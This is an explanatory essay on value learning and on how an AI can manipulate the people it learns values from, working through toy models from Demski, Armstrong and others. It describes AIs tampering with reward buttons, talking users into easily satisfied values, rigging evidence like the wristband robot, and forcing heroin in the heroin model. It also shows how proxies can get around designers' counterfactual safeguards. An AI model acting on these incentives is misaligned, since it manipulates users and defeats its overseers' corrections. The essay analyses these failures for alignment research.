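# Value amplification and learning human values from people who can be manipulated

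## Learning values from people whose values can change

Value learning means designing an artificial intelligence (AI) to infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices or their answers to questions, and to act on what it infers. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Dewey objected that maximizing reward is different from any goal people have, so a very capable reinforcement learner would often work against them. A value learner starts without knowing its goal. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the goal, and it infers the goal from that evidence.

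People's values change, and an AI that acts on what it has learned can cause the change. An assistant that learns what someone likes by talking to them can also persuade them to like something else. *Value Learning*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, lists this as a potential challenge for the approach. Manipulation means changing a person's values or judgements in a way that should not count as finding out what they value, though people disagree about which changes fit that description.

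### An assistant that orders dinner

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for a user but does not yet know what she cares about. It considers two hypotheses, that she cares mostly about her health or that she cares mostly about taste. Each hypothesis is a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person values more.

| Dinner | If she cares about health | If she cares about taste | Average at 50:50 |
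|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Burger | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Noodle soup | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Before it has any evidence, the assistant gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. It weights the two columns by these probabilities and adds them up for each dinner. Soup has the highest total, so the assistant orders it, although soup is not the best dinner under either hypothesis.

The arithmetic extends a standard formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given A times the utility of o:

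EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

A value learner averages a second time, over the utility functions it considers possible, each weighted by its probability given the evidence so far:

V(A) = Σ P(U | evidence) × EU(A, scored by U)

Each order in the table has one certain outcome, so only the second average matters there.

Now the assistant sees the user looking up the calories in a dish. Suppose people who care about health do this 80% of the time and people who care about taste do it 20% of the time. The assistant updates its probabilities in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted what it saw, so the probability that the user cares about health rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Salad now averages 6.8, soup 6.2 and the burger 2, so the assistant orders salad.

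The assistant could also ask her. If she answers truthfully, it will serve either a salad worth 8 or a burger worth 10, which at the prior averages 9 and easily beats the soup. But this holds only if the assistant scores each dinner by the utility function it will have after hearing the answer. By its present 50:50 average, salad and burger are worth 5 each, so asking gains it nothing. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point with a drone that must bring a sandwich either to someone's home or to their workplace. Judged by its present average, the drone gains nothing by finding out where the person is. A value learner therefore has to judge plans by what it will later believe about values, or it has no reason to learn. Judging plans this way also creates the risk of manipulation.

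The example so far treats the user's values as fixed. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility assume an agent with stable values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of the methods developers use to fit AI systems to people's preferences. These methods model preferences with a single, static reward function (a utility function that scores each step), but real preferences change, sometimes because of the AI. It is also not obvious that an AI should try to keep them fixed. In London and Mohseni's models of bargaining, agents that refine their preferences tend to leave every party better off.

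People disagree about how much this damages value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the most demanding version, in which an AI learns a utility function good enough that it can pursue what people care about better than they could. A reader objected in the comments that different life experiences would give a person different values. Shah agreed that even someone's considered life goals could depend on which convincing moral argument they happened to hear. If so, he wrote, there is good reason to think that the search for one true human utility function is doomed. The reader was less pessimistic, and suggested that an AI might first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and then learn the full utility function only from lives of that sort.

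### Why a small error can matter

A slightly wrong utility function may do little harm while the AI has few options. Say the assistant's model of taste leaves out salt, so it scores one dish in a thousand far too high. A local café with ten dishes has about a 1% chance of serving one of these. If the assistant can search 100,000 recipes, it will find about a hundred of them, and their inflated scores will put them at the top of its list. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that correlates with what people want tends to stop doing so once someone optimizes it hard.

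Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) treats the law as background to the question of how to direct an AI at human values without writing them all out. Demski claims that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The salt example supports a weaker claim, because whether an approximation is good enough depends largely on how hard the AI searches and on what the error is. A commenter on the post worried instead that calling a function approximate assumes an exact one exists, when human values may be too fuzzy for that.

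### Value amplification

Demski argues that even a perfect model of the user, one that could predict her verdict on any plan, would not be enough for an assistant. People care about much more than they can inspect, so an AI that picks whichever plan would get the best verdict will favour plans that look good in the part people can see, at the expense of the part they cannot. A user can compare two dinners well enough, but she cannot compare two farming policies that each affect soil and prices for decades, so her first impression of them is a poor target for the AI.

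Value amplification is the attempt to specify what people would judge if they could evaluate options better than they can now. Demski writes that it is easy to say that people evaluate their own values imprecisely, but hard to say what it would mean for them to do it more precisely. He asks that a proposal include both an abstract statement of what amplified judgement is and a concrete method of reaching it. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges.

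John Wentworth, whose earlier post Demski was trying to clarify, commented that "precisely" was slightly the wrong word, because people rarely evaluate everything they value and don't need to. If someone's utility is a sum of many terms and a decision affects only the third, they only need to compare the third term under each option. A person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai and never think about it, because almost nothing they do predictably affects that stranger. On this view, amplification has to help people compare options that differ in complicated ways, which is a smaller task than computing their total utility. A powerful AI would, however, produce many such options.

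Better information does not settle what counts as a better judgement. Demski gives the example of someone who grew up trying to please the ghosts of her ancestors, and who explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. She might keep the old rules and drop the explanation. She might drop every rule she had justified through ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which of her values she would have come to anyway. Perhaps an AI could predict which of these she would do. But she does not trust her own reaction in advance, and would want to think first about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts. The AI could therefore be right about her reaction and still not be justified in acting on it. One commenter found the case contrived, since few people have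 values that mostly depend on a single belief. It still shows that people may not endorse a judgement even if an AI correctly predicts they would make it.

### The easy, hard and very hard problems of wireheading

Wireheading is named after the idea of a wire that directly stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. In AI, it means getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. Demski distinguished an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one in an August 2017 post, and added a very hard one in January 2021.

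In the easy problem, the AI tampers with its own reward. Suppose the dinner assistant earns a point whenever the user presses a "good meal" button. The plan that earns the most points is to take control of the button and hold it down. Demski considers this solvable with a design he credits to Dewey, in which the AI evaluates each plan with its utility function while planning, instead of maximizing future reward. A plan to seize the button then scores badly because it doesn't provide dinner.

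In the hard problem, the AI changes the person's values. In the earlier table, asking the user what she wants is worth 9 on average. Suppose the assistant is persuasive enough to make her care only about taste, and its designers have told it to satisfy whatever values she has when the food arrives. Persuading her and serving a burger is then worth 10 for certain, because taste is easier to satisfy than health. *Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick test for this fault, which is whether pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected utility for the AI. This assistant has the fault, because pressing the button would have positive expected utility for it.

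Demski attributes the incentive to manipulate to a combination of two conditions: the AI is still uncertain about the person's values, and it has to act in the meantime. Without the uncertainty, the assistant would have one settled utility function. If that function were the health column, a burger would be worth 0 whatever the user could be persuaded to say, so the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her. (It might still have other reasons to influence her, such as stopping her from cancelling the salad.) If the assistant were uncertain but unable to act, it could only watch until it had finished learning. Real systems are uncertain and have to act anyway. Shah lists acting on a utility function before it has converged among the practical problems that can be ignored only by assuming unlimited data and computing power. While the uncertainty lasts, the assistant is in effect instructed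 to serve whatever the user turns out to value, which depends partly on what the assistant does.

Careful updating offers a partial defence. If the assistant knows that its sales talk would make anyone say "taste", then her saying so is no evidence, and the probability should stay at one half. *Value learners & wireheading* reports a more general result from Dewey, that an agent with a well-behaved probability distribution cannot deliberately raise the probability that one particular utility function is the true one. The defence works if the assistant is trying to learn what she valued before it spoke. If the designers instead made her values at dinner time the target, the defence fails because the talk changes those values. It also fails if the updating rule ignores the talk's effect on what she says.

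Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, gives a reason to expect pressure on these weak points. He argues that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values when it learns new ones, and those existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to interfere. He reports a full solution for agents that work with probabilities over utility functions, but adds that this class may be too narrow.

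The incentive can also arise without any uncertainty about what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. Developers had trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly and truly content. She endorses what happened, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Training the assistant to maximize her later satisfaction is enough to produce this outcome, even if it is never unsure what she wants. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the earlier or the later Alice has the authority to decide. Some people would not rule out letting an AI change their values. In the discussion under Shah's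 post, one participant wrote that they wanted freedom from manipulation only because they did not know how to let an AI argue them into new values safely.

An AI could be designed to help only the user as she is at this moment, or was a moment ago. None of its actions could change her at that point in time, so it would gain nothing by trying to manipulate her, but its goal would shift whenever she changed. Demski thinks this approach also fails in sufficiently strange thought experiments. In one, an AI with a time machine could go back and change her. In another, an AI serves the conclusions of an imaginary society deliberating under ideal conditions, and that society would build a simulation containing an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberation, the AI would have a motive to manipulate even this improved judgement, making the society's values as easy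 to satisfy as possible. A commenter doubted the time-machine case, because an AI could first determine the user's present values and then keep them fixed when simulating the effects of its actions.

Demski uses these scenarios to state the very hard problem, in which manipulation remains possible no matter what the designers do, without claiming that anyone should worry about these scenarios in particular. He asks what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with someone, without manipulating them, when it could manipulate them at any time. He doubts that a perfect solution exists. The best proposal he had seen, which he thought came from Stuart Armstrong, is to remove the manipulative causal routes from the AI's model before it decides. The dinner assistant would then plan as though its sales talk had no effect, so talk followed by a burger would be worth 5, the same as a burger without the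 talk, and asking would still be worth 9. Demski did not know how a designer should tell manipulative routes from innocent ones. He also noted that the outcome would depend heavily on the prior, most of all with people who would accept any value the AI suggested.

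## A person who accepts any value the AI suggests

An influence path is a causal route that runs from the AI's action, through a person's values or judgements, to the score the AI gives its plan. If these manipulative routes have not been removed, the AI's planning takes into account that its words may change what someone values, which will raise or lower its score.

### Steering people to the value that scores highest

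Stuart Armstrong describes the goal of such an AI as a sum over many utility functions u, in which each term amounts to "maximise u if the human agrees to maximise u". In symbols:

Score = Σ I(u) × u(outcome)

Here I(u) is 1 if the person agrees to u and 0 if she does not. If the AI cannot change her values, this is a reasonable way to write down "satisfy her preferences", because the AI maximizes only the term she agrees to. But if it can change them, it can choose which term counts as well as the outcome, so it gains by steering her to the utility function it can satisfy most fully, as in the hard problem of wireheading. Armstrong thinks people are very open to this kind of manipulation, since drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give them almost any set of values.

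The blog post *Cake, or death!* gives a fuller formula that allows for uncertainty. The AI picks the action a that maximizes

Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ u(w) × P(u is correct | w) ]

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, each weighted by its probability given the evidence e and the action a. The inner sum runs over utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is correct in that world. When the dinner assistant chose between salad and soup, its weights on utility functions depended only on evidence it already had. Here they depend on the world, which the AI's action helps determine. If "correct" means "the person agrees to it", the AI can make a utility function correct by talking her into it.

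An AI can sometimes get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask, without changing anyone's values. *cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (corrigibility is a system's openness to correction by people) describes an AI that considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and that finds deaths easier to cause. It can settle the question by asking someone. There are 100 people called Happy Harry, who would all answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who would answer "death". Suppose a day's work produces ten cakes or thirty deaths, and each counts for one point. Asking a Harry then leads to 10 points and asking Gertrude leads to 30, so an AI that accepts any single answer as final will seek out Gertrude.

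Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a similar fault in a concert hall robot. The robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point whenever it asks a guest for ID. Human staff check 1% of the guests whose ID the robot did not ask for, and the robot loses a point if they find that it decided wrongly. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and judging this by a guest's looks gives the right answer two times out of three.

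If the designers reward only the first job, the robot gives wristbands to the guests who look old enough. If they reward only the second, it serves the guests who have wristbands. If they reward both, it gives everyone a wristband. Giving one to a guest who looks too young earns about 0.99 points on average, nearly all of it from the drink the robot will sell later, while refusing earns 0. The wristband was meant to be evidence about the guest, but the robot now hands it out to raise its own score. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's actions can change the event's probability. A person's agreement is riggable in the same sense whenever the AI can persuade her.

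### Why the choice of scale decides which value wins

A utility function compares outcomes by assigning each one a number. Multiplying all the numbers by ten, or adding three to each, would not change the choices of a person with that utility function. The numbers therefore have no natural size, and their size is irrelevant for an AI that serves one known set of values.

The scale and zero point of each value's scores matter a great deal to an AI with an intact influence path. The persuasive dinner assistant made its user care about taste because a burger scored 10 for taste and a salad only 8 for health. Doubling every number in the health column raises the salad's score to 16, so the assistant talks her into caring about health instead. Adding three to each number in that column has the same effect, because the salad then scores 11 against the burger's 10. The user, the menu and the assistant's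 powers of persuasion are the same in all three versions, so the choice of numbers alone determines which value she ends up with.

Armstrong saw a possible test for manipulation in this. Many ways of writing "satisfy human preferences" are equivalent if the AI cannot influence people's values but very different if it can. So a designer could rescale or shift some of the utility functions and check whether this changes which values the AI would steer people toward. Under this proposal, if the learning process is honest, people's final values should not depend sensitively on the values the designers first gave the AI.

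### Fanatics and yes-men

The test works if the only thing the AI can do to people is turn them into what Armstrong calls engineered fanatics, who hold one particular set of values because the AI put it there. Rescaling changes which fanatic the AI would prefer to make, and a designer who compares the two versions would notice the difference.

The AI might instead turn the user into a yes-man, someone who accepts any value it suggests. Suppose the dinner assistant has to persuade the user in the morning but learns only in the evening whether the burger bar is open, which it is half the time. A user made fanatical about taste gets a burger worth 10 when the bar is open and soup worth 7 when it is closed, an average of 8.5. A user made fanatical about health gets salad worth 8 every time. With a yes-man, the assistant can wait until the evening, then suggest taste if the bar is open and health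 if it is closed, for an average of 9.

Ignoring the effort of persuasion, a yes-man is worth at least as much to the AI as a fanatic, however the designers scale the columns, because the AI can always get a yes-man to agree to whatever a fanatic would have believed. AIs with very different starting goals therefore produce the same kind of person. The test only detects results that vary with the AI's starting values, so it misses this case, although this is arguably the more thorough form of manipulation. Armstrong conceded that his idea fails here.

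The sum above is also flawed because it allows a yes-man to agree to two utility functions at once. If the user says yes to health and then to taste, and both terms count, noodle soup scores 6 + 7 = 13, more than any other dinner. Requiring the I(u) terms to add up to one fixes this, but the AI can still decide which term gets the one.

### Cutting the influence path

Demski's extreme case, the perfectly manipulable person, is someone who is a yes-man from the start. She takes on whatever values the AI suggests, with no effort on its part. An AI with an intact influence path would simply suggest the easiest values it could find. To prevent this, its designers cut the influence path, the remedy Demski credits to Armstrong, so that the AI plans as though its suggestions had no effect on her values. (Formal versions do this by changing a diagram of causes and effects.)

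*The Pointers Problem* states what happens next in one sentence, without a derivation. One possible derivation starts with a message m that suggests a set of values, and the utility function U_m that the person has after hearing it. A plan consists of m and a further action x. With the path intact, the AI gives the plan the score U_m(x) and looks for the combination of m and x with the highest score.

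With the path cut, the score can no longer depend on which message the AI sends. But the model still needs probabilities for the person's values so that the AI can score x. The AI knows only that her values match the message she hears. Before it decides, it is uncertain which message that will be and gives each message m a prior probability P(m), so it also gives probability P(m) to her having the utility function U_m. Cutting the path keeps these probabilities fixed, whatever message the AI considers sending.

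The last step is the ordinary one of averaging over the possibilities:

V(x) = Σ P(m) × U_m(x)

The proposal succeeds in removing the AI's incentive to suggest one set of values over another, because the message in the plan no longer affects the score. However, the AI maximizes a weighted sum of several utility functions and treats that sum as a single utility function.

The formula has the same shape as the one for an ordinary value learner, which takes its weights from evidence about the person, but here the weights are the probabilities of the AI's own possible utterances. A weight of 0.7 on "care about health" means that the AI was 70% likely to say it, not that 70% of people care about health or that this user probably does.

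Such weights can depend on trivial things. Suppose the AI gives equal probability to every sentence it can say, and nine of those sentences would make the user care about taste while one would make her care about health. Taste gets a weight of 0.9. If an engineer adds eighty more sentences recommending health, the weights become 0.1 for taste and 0.9 for health, even though nobody has learned anything about the user.

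P(m) also may not exist for every kind of AI. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from DeepMind, points out that in control theory and reinforcement learning the agent stands outside the probabilistic model. Its actions are options to choose from and have no probabilities of their own. For such a system, Demski's mixture is undefined until a designer supplies the weights, which at least makes it clear who is responsible for them. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every sentence it might produce. Its weights would reflect how often people wrote similar things in its training text, which is some evidence of human opinion but a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

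Another problem arises if the AI can predict its own recommendations. If it becomes certain that it will recommend health, then P(m) is 1 for that message and 0 for all others, so the mixture reduces to the single utility function the AI expected to suggest. The AI would serve taste instead if it were certain that it would recommend taste. Either prediction would be correct, and nothing about the person favours one over the other.

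### A worked example

The example in this section is invented and does not come from Demski or Armstrong. The AI can suggest one of two sets of values, A or B, and can take one of three actions. Action a is ideal for someone with values A and worthless to someone with values B. Action b is the reverse, and action d is a compromise worth 0.6 to either person. The prior probability that the AI suggests A is p.

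| Action | U_A | U_B | Mixture | Mixture with U_B multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | p | p |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 10 × (1 − p) |
| d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 − 5.4p |

With the influence path intact, the AI can get 1 either by suggesting A and doing a or by suggesting B and doing b. It is indifferent between the two and never chooses the compromise.

With the path cut, the AI compares the numbers in the fourth column. It picks a if p is above 0.6, b if p is below 0.4, and the compromise d if p is in between. At p = 0.5, for instance, a and b each score 0.5 and d scores 0.6.

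At p = 0.5, the AI has to suggest a value, and the person will accept whichever one it suggests. If it suggests A, she comes to hold U_A, the AI does d, and she gets 0.6 when a would have given her 1. If it suggests B, she gets 0.6 when b would have given her 1. Either way, she loses 0.4 by the standard she holds at the end. Nobody holds the mixture that the AI is maximizing. The loss is real, though it might be worth accepting to remove the incentive to manipulate.

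Multiplying U_B by ten moves the thresholds, so the AI now picks a only if it was at least about 94% likely to suggest A, and picks b whenever that probability is below about 87%. At p = 0.8, where it previously chose a, b now scores 2, d scores 1.68 and a scores 0.8. So the AI's choice still depends on the scale of the utility functions after its designers cut the path.

Cutting the path does stop shifts in the scores from affecting the AI's choice. If someone adds three to every score under U_B, each action in the mixture gains the same amount, 3 × (1 − p), so their order stays the same. With the path intact, the same change would have made the AI steer everyone to B. Cutting the path therefore removes one of the two arbitrary influences Armstrong identified, but not the other.

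This also suggests a correction to his claim that rescaled goals are equivalent whenever the AI cannot influence people. They are equivalent if the AI knows which values the person has. If it must act while unsure, scale affects how it weighs one possible set of values against another, even when it cannot influence her. The test he proposed would therefore sometimes flag an AI that was uncertain about her values but was not manipulating her.

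An unlikely suggestion can also determine what the AI does if its utility function has a large enough scale. The AI might have a 1% chance of suggesting a third set of values, C. Under U_C, a new action c scores 1,000 and all other actions score 0, while under U_A and U_B, c scores 0. In the mixture, c is worth 10 and no other action is worth more than 1, so the AI would do c even for a person who had never heard of C.

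A designer could respond by putting all the utility functions on a common scale before mixing them, but the thresholds would depend on which scale the designer chose. If the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0, c is worth only 0.01, too low to be chosen. The designer could instead equalize the gap between the average score and the best score across utility functions, or equalize how much the scores vary. People's choices do not determine which rule is right, since every rescaled version of a utility function fits those choices equally well.

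### When the person only sometimes gives in

Nobody is perfectly manipulable, and Demski offers the case as an extreme. The example can be extended to someone more stubborn. Suppose a person starts with values A. When the AI suggests a value, she adopts it with probability k and otherwise keeps the values she had.

She can end up with values A in two ways. With probability 1 − k she ignores the AI, and with probability k × p she gives in and the AI happened to suggest A. The weight on U_A in the cut model is therefore

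(1 − k) + k × p

and the rest of the weight, k × (1 − p), falls on U_B. If k is 0, the AI gives her own values a weight of 1. If k is 1, her own values have vanished from the formula and only p is left.

If p = 0.2, the AI is much more likely to suggest B, and the weight on the person's own values is 1 − 0.8k. The AI does a, which is what she wants, when k is below 0.5. It does the compromise d when k is between 0.5 and 0.75, and b, which is worth nothing to her as she is now, when k is above 0.75. If U_B also carries the tenfold scale, these thresholds fall to about 0.08 and 0.16, so the AI does b even if she gives in only one time in six.

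These cases are harder to excuse than the perfectly manipulable one. When someone has no values until the AI speaks to her, it is not obvious what the AI should do for her, and any answer has to come from somewhere other than her. But the person in these cases already has values, and the AI may disregard them, even though it knows what they are, because she is easily persuaded. It may do this even if she has not been persuaded of anything, based only on suggestions it could make but might never make.

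The fault lies in what replaces the route that the designers removed from the AI's model. Demski's version uses an average over everything the AI might say. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead describe a "policy counterfactual", in which the designers choose a default policy and have the AI use the result that policy would have produced. For the concert robot, the designers replace "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". Always checking ID would be a bad way to run a concert, but the robot only has to estimate what the check would have found. Since that depends on the guest's age, which the robot cannot change, the robot now gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are old enough.

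An AI could likewise use silence as its default and serve the values the person would have had if it had said nothing. In the example, she would have had values A, so the AI would do a for every value of k. This looks clearly better than taking the average, provided that she had values of her own before the AI spoke and that silence is a sensible default. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone who has consulted the same assistant every day for ten years.

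Changing the default policy does not solve the problem for a perfectly manipulable person, because the values it yields still depend on the designers' choice of default. If they choose "always suggest B", she would have had values B, and B gets all the weight. Armstrong and O'Rourke's ID check works because the guest has a date of birth, which the robot can discover but cannot alter. The perfectly manipulable person has no comparable fact for the AI to discover, since her answer depends only on what it says.

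### Learning from a reply the AI caused

So far the AI has planned and acted without listening to the person's reply. In practice it would hear the reply and presumably learn from it. Demski doesn't discuss this step, and neither do Armstrong and O'Rourke for this case, so the argument here extends theirs.

For the perfectly manipulable person with p = 0.2, the AI's weight on A is below 0.4, so it intends to do b. In the cut model, no message is better than any other, so the AI chooses what to say on other grounds, such as brevity, and happens to suggest A. She adopts A and tells the AI that A is what she cares about.

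If the AI interprets this reply with the same cut model, it wrongly treats the reply as good evidence that she held A all along, because in that model its words had no effect on her values. Suppose the AI assumes that people report their values correctly 90% of the time. Its weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.69, which is enough to make it switch from b to a. If she repeats herself and the AI treats this as a second, independent report, the weight rises to 0.95. The AI is only confirming its own suggestion, since she would have confirmed B just as sincerely if the shorter sentence had recommended B.

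After two replies, the prior that was supposed to fix the AI's values no longer matters, and the result depends on a chance choice of wording. The AI didn't choose A in order to be proved right, and it would have predicted the same reply if it had said something else.

The AI may even prefer to ask the person what she values. At p = 0.5, the best it can do without asking is the compromise, worth 0.6. In the cut model, asking her and then acting on an accurate answer is worth 1, so it asks. She is so suggestible that the phrasing of the question determines her answer, but the AI has no reason to phrase it carefully because its model treats all phrasings alike.

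Ortega and colleagues analyse a closely related mistake, which they call self-delusion. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The designers build a model from the behaviour of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A system then uses the model to imitate the expert, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say the first. In the data, the expert opened the first box only when the prize was there. So if the system treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the first box, even though the true probability is still one half.

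Their remedy is to have the system treat its own actions as interventions, which in the notation of causal models means conditioning on do(a) instead of a. An intervention gives no evidence about what came before it, so, as Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The probability that the prize is in the first box stays at one half when the system picks that box, and changes only when the system looks inside.

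That remedy is not enough for the suggestible person, because the AI in the example already follows it. The AI draws no conclusions from having said "A". It misinterprets her reply because the designers have deleted from its model the causal link between its words and that reply. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the consequences of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure. They add that if opening a box somehow caused the prize to be there, the system would be right to conclude that its choice had fixed the prize's location. Causation does run in that direction with the perfectly manipulable person. The AI's words determine her values, but its model leaves out this effect.

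The AI therefore needs two models, an accurate one for learning from what people say and a cut one for scoring plans. The accurate model lets it discount her reply, as a careful dinner assistant would discount the effect of its own sales talk, so the weight on A stays at 0.2. This restores Demski's mixture, but it also means the AI can never improve on that mixture, however long they talk.

With a more stubborn person, the accurate model learns something, mostly from disagreement. Suppose the AI doesn't know which values she started with, and assume now that she always reports her values correctly. If it suggests B and she answers "A", she must have held A already, because suggesting B could not have led her to A. If it suggests A and she answers "A", she may have held A already or may have just given in. Because the AI learns more when people resist it, it has an awkward incentive to argue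 against whatever it suspects they believe, even though each such test has some chance of converting them.

If the designers combine the two models carelessly, the AI can again raise its score by influencing what she says, this time by changing its own future opinion of her values. Suppose that, while planning, it uses the accurate model to predict her reply, and also predicts that it will later interpret that reply with the cut model and score its actions accordingly. It can then predict that if it suggests A, she will reply "A", and it will come to believe that she values A and give itself a high score for satisfying A.

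### Sally and Ben

Demski's second objection to cutting the path is that the resulting plans can depend on false predictions. The AI is supposed to help Sally, who created it, and must not manipulate her. Ben is in the same room, hears the same messages, and is as easy to influence as she is. Because the AI's designers have cut the path that runs through Sally, it plans as if only Ben could be swayed. It may therefore rely on the two of them reacting differently to a remark, when they will react the same way.

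Suppose the AI is organizing dinner for Ben and Sally. It mentions how good the seafood is at a restaurant by the harbour. It expects Ben to want to go and Sally to stay at home, so it books a table for one and orders soup for her. But Sally goes to the harbour too, where she has no seat, and her soup is left on the doorstep. The AI did not want to manipulate Sally, but its remark influenced her in a way its plan had ruled out.

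An AI that was merely unsure about Sally's reaction might have booked a second chair just in case. This one doesn't, because a precaution against something that cannot happen is a waste of money. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the general pattern "effective disbelief". An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin may land heads but gets a fixed reward whenever it does, because losing the bet then doesn't reduce its reward. Their definition covers only events that the agent cannot make more or less likely. The AI can influence Sally's reaction, but the consequence is similar, because the AI plans only for a reaction that the real Sally would not have.

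Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, find the same weakness in a more realistic case. An algorithm in a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent, with the goal of getting the player to spend money. If it picks a strong opponent with an expensive, flashy sword, the new player loses, concludes that the sword was the reason, and buys one. Before the match, the player knew that an ordinary longsword was cheaper and just as good. To prevent this, the designers make the algorithm predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the weapons. This works in the case described so far, because the algorithm then predicts that the player will buy the cheap longsword whoever the opponent is, and gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

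Then Armstrong and Gorman replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns something about how to fight with one. The designers have frozen the player's opinion but not the player's skill. The algorithm must now predict what someone would buy if the match had taught them to use a mace without changing their opinion of maces. Its data include no such person, because skill and opinion always change together there, so the data fit two assumptions equally well. If the algorithm assumes that purchases follow opinion, the method still works. If it assumes that purchases follow skill, it keeps promoting the mace as though nobody had intervened.

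More data might settle the matter, but in an unattractive way. The few real players who fit the description would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would end up treating every player based on how this artist behaves.

Skill and opinion vary together in the game, as Ben's and Sally's reactions do in the room. In both cases, the designers hold one of the two fixed in the AI's model, even though they change together in reality. In the harbour dinner example, the resulting plan fails. The mace example shows that the AI can also use what it is still allowed to consider as a proxy for what it is not. If Ben's reaction always matches Sally's, the AI can get around the cut by predicting how pleased Sally will be from how pleased Ben looks.

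The designers could hold more things fixed. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post proposed freezing the player's skill as well as the opinion, which makes the imagined player less strange. In the other case, the AI would plan as though neither Sally nor Ben could be swayed, so it would at least expect them to behave alike. But the commenter also noted that each further freeze makes the algorithm less able to pursue its goal in the real world, and that anyone who intends to freeze everything could pick the opponents with a random number generator. Similarly, an AI would have trouble organizing a dinner if it planned as though nobody responded to anything it said.

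A less drastic fix would be to freeze only the values the AI uses to score plans, and to predict everyone's behaviour, including Sally's, with the accurate model. The AI would then predict that both of them will go to the harbour, so it would book two chairs, and it would judge the evening by what Sally wanted beforehand. This would solve the problem of the missing chair, but the AI would have to tell Sally's values apart from her reactions, and most of its evidence about her values is what she says and does.

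## A drug example in which better prediction makes the AI worse

An AI that judges the evening by what Sally wanted beforehand has to work out her values from her behaviour, some of which the AI caused. Predicting people well may not be enough to do this. Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Heroin model* describes an AI that behaves sensibly while it knows little about people and badly once it predicts them perfectly.

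Armstrong was answering the argument that an AI would seem to have no reason to manipulate anyone under some value-learning designs. In these designs, the AI treats a person's preferences as a historical fact, which it can discover but cannot alter. Armstrong has in mind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's preferences from what she does and tries to satisfy them.

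### Two actions and five reactions

The AI either forces heroin on a person or leaves her alone. She can then react in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin, through indifference, to strongly avoiding it. These reactions have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what she wants. She will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on her, and will moderately avoid it if the AI doesn't.

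The AI considers 25 utility functions. Five are simple, ranging from "strongly likes heroin" to "strongly dislikes heroin". The other twenty are compound. Each follows one simple function if the AI forces the drug on the person and a different one if it doesn't.

| Utility function | AI forces heroin | AI leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
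| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Strongly likes it if forced to take it, otherwise dislikes it | 2 | 1 |

The AI also needs a rule that connects preferences to behaviour, which Armstrong writes as μ. He uses the simplest rule, which assumes that people are rational and that she therefore always reacts as her utility function implies.

At first the AI knows nothing about how people react to heroin, but it has a hint that they think it is bad. It gives "dislikes" and "strongly dislikes" a probability of 0.45 each. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to "strongly likes", the scores would be

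Forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Leaving her alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

So the AI leaves her alone.

Now suppose the AI learns everything about human behaviour before it decides. It can predict that she will crave heroin if it forces the drug on her and avoid heroin if it doesn't. If she is rational, only the compound function in the last row of the table explains both reactions. That function gives 2 for forcing and 1 for leaving her alone, so the AI forces the drug on her.

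No behaviour could have shown the AI that its assumption was wrong. She could react in five ways with the drug and five without, and each of the 25 combinations fits exactly one of the 25 utility functions. The AI forces the drug on her because her craving afterwards would be stronger than her reluctance beforehand. If she had strongly avoided heroin while sober, both actions would have scored 2 and the AI would have been indifferent.

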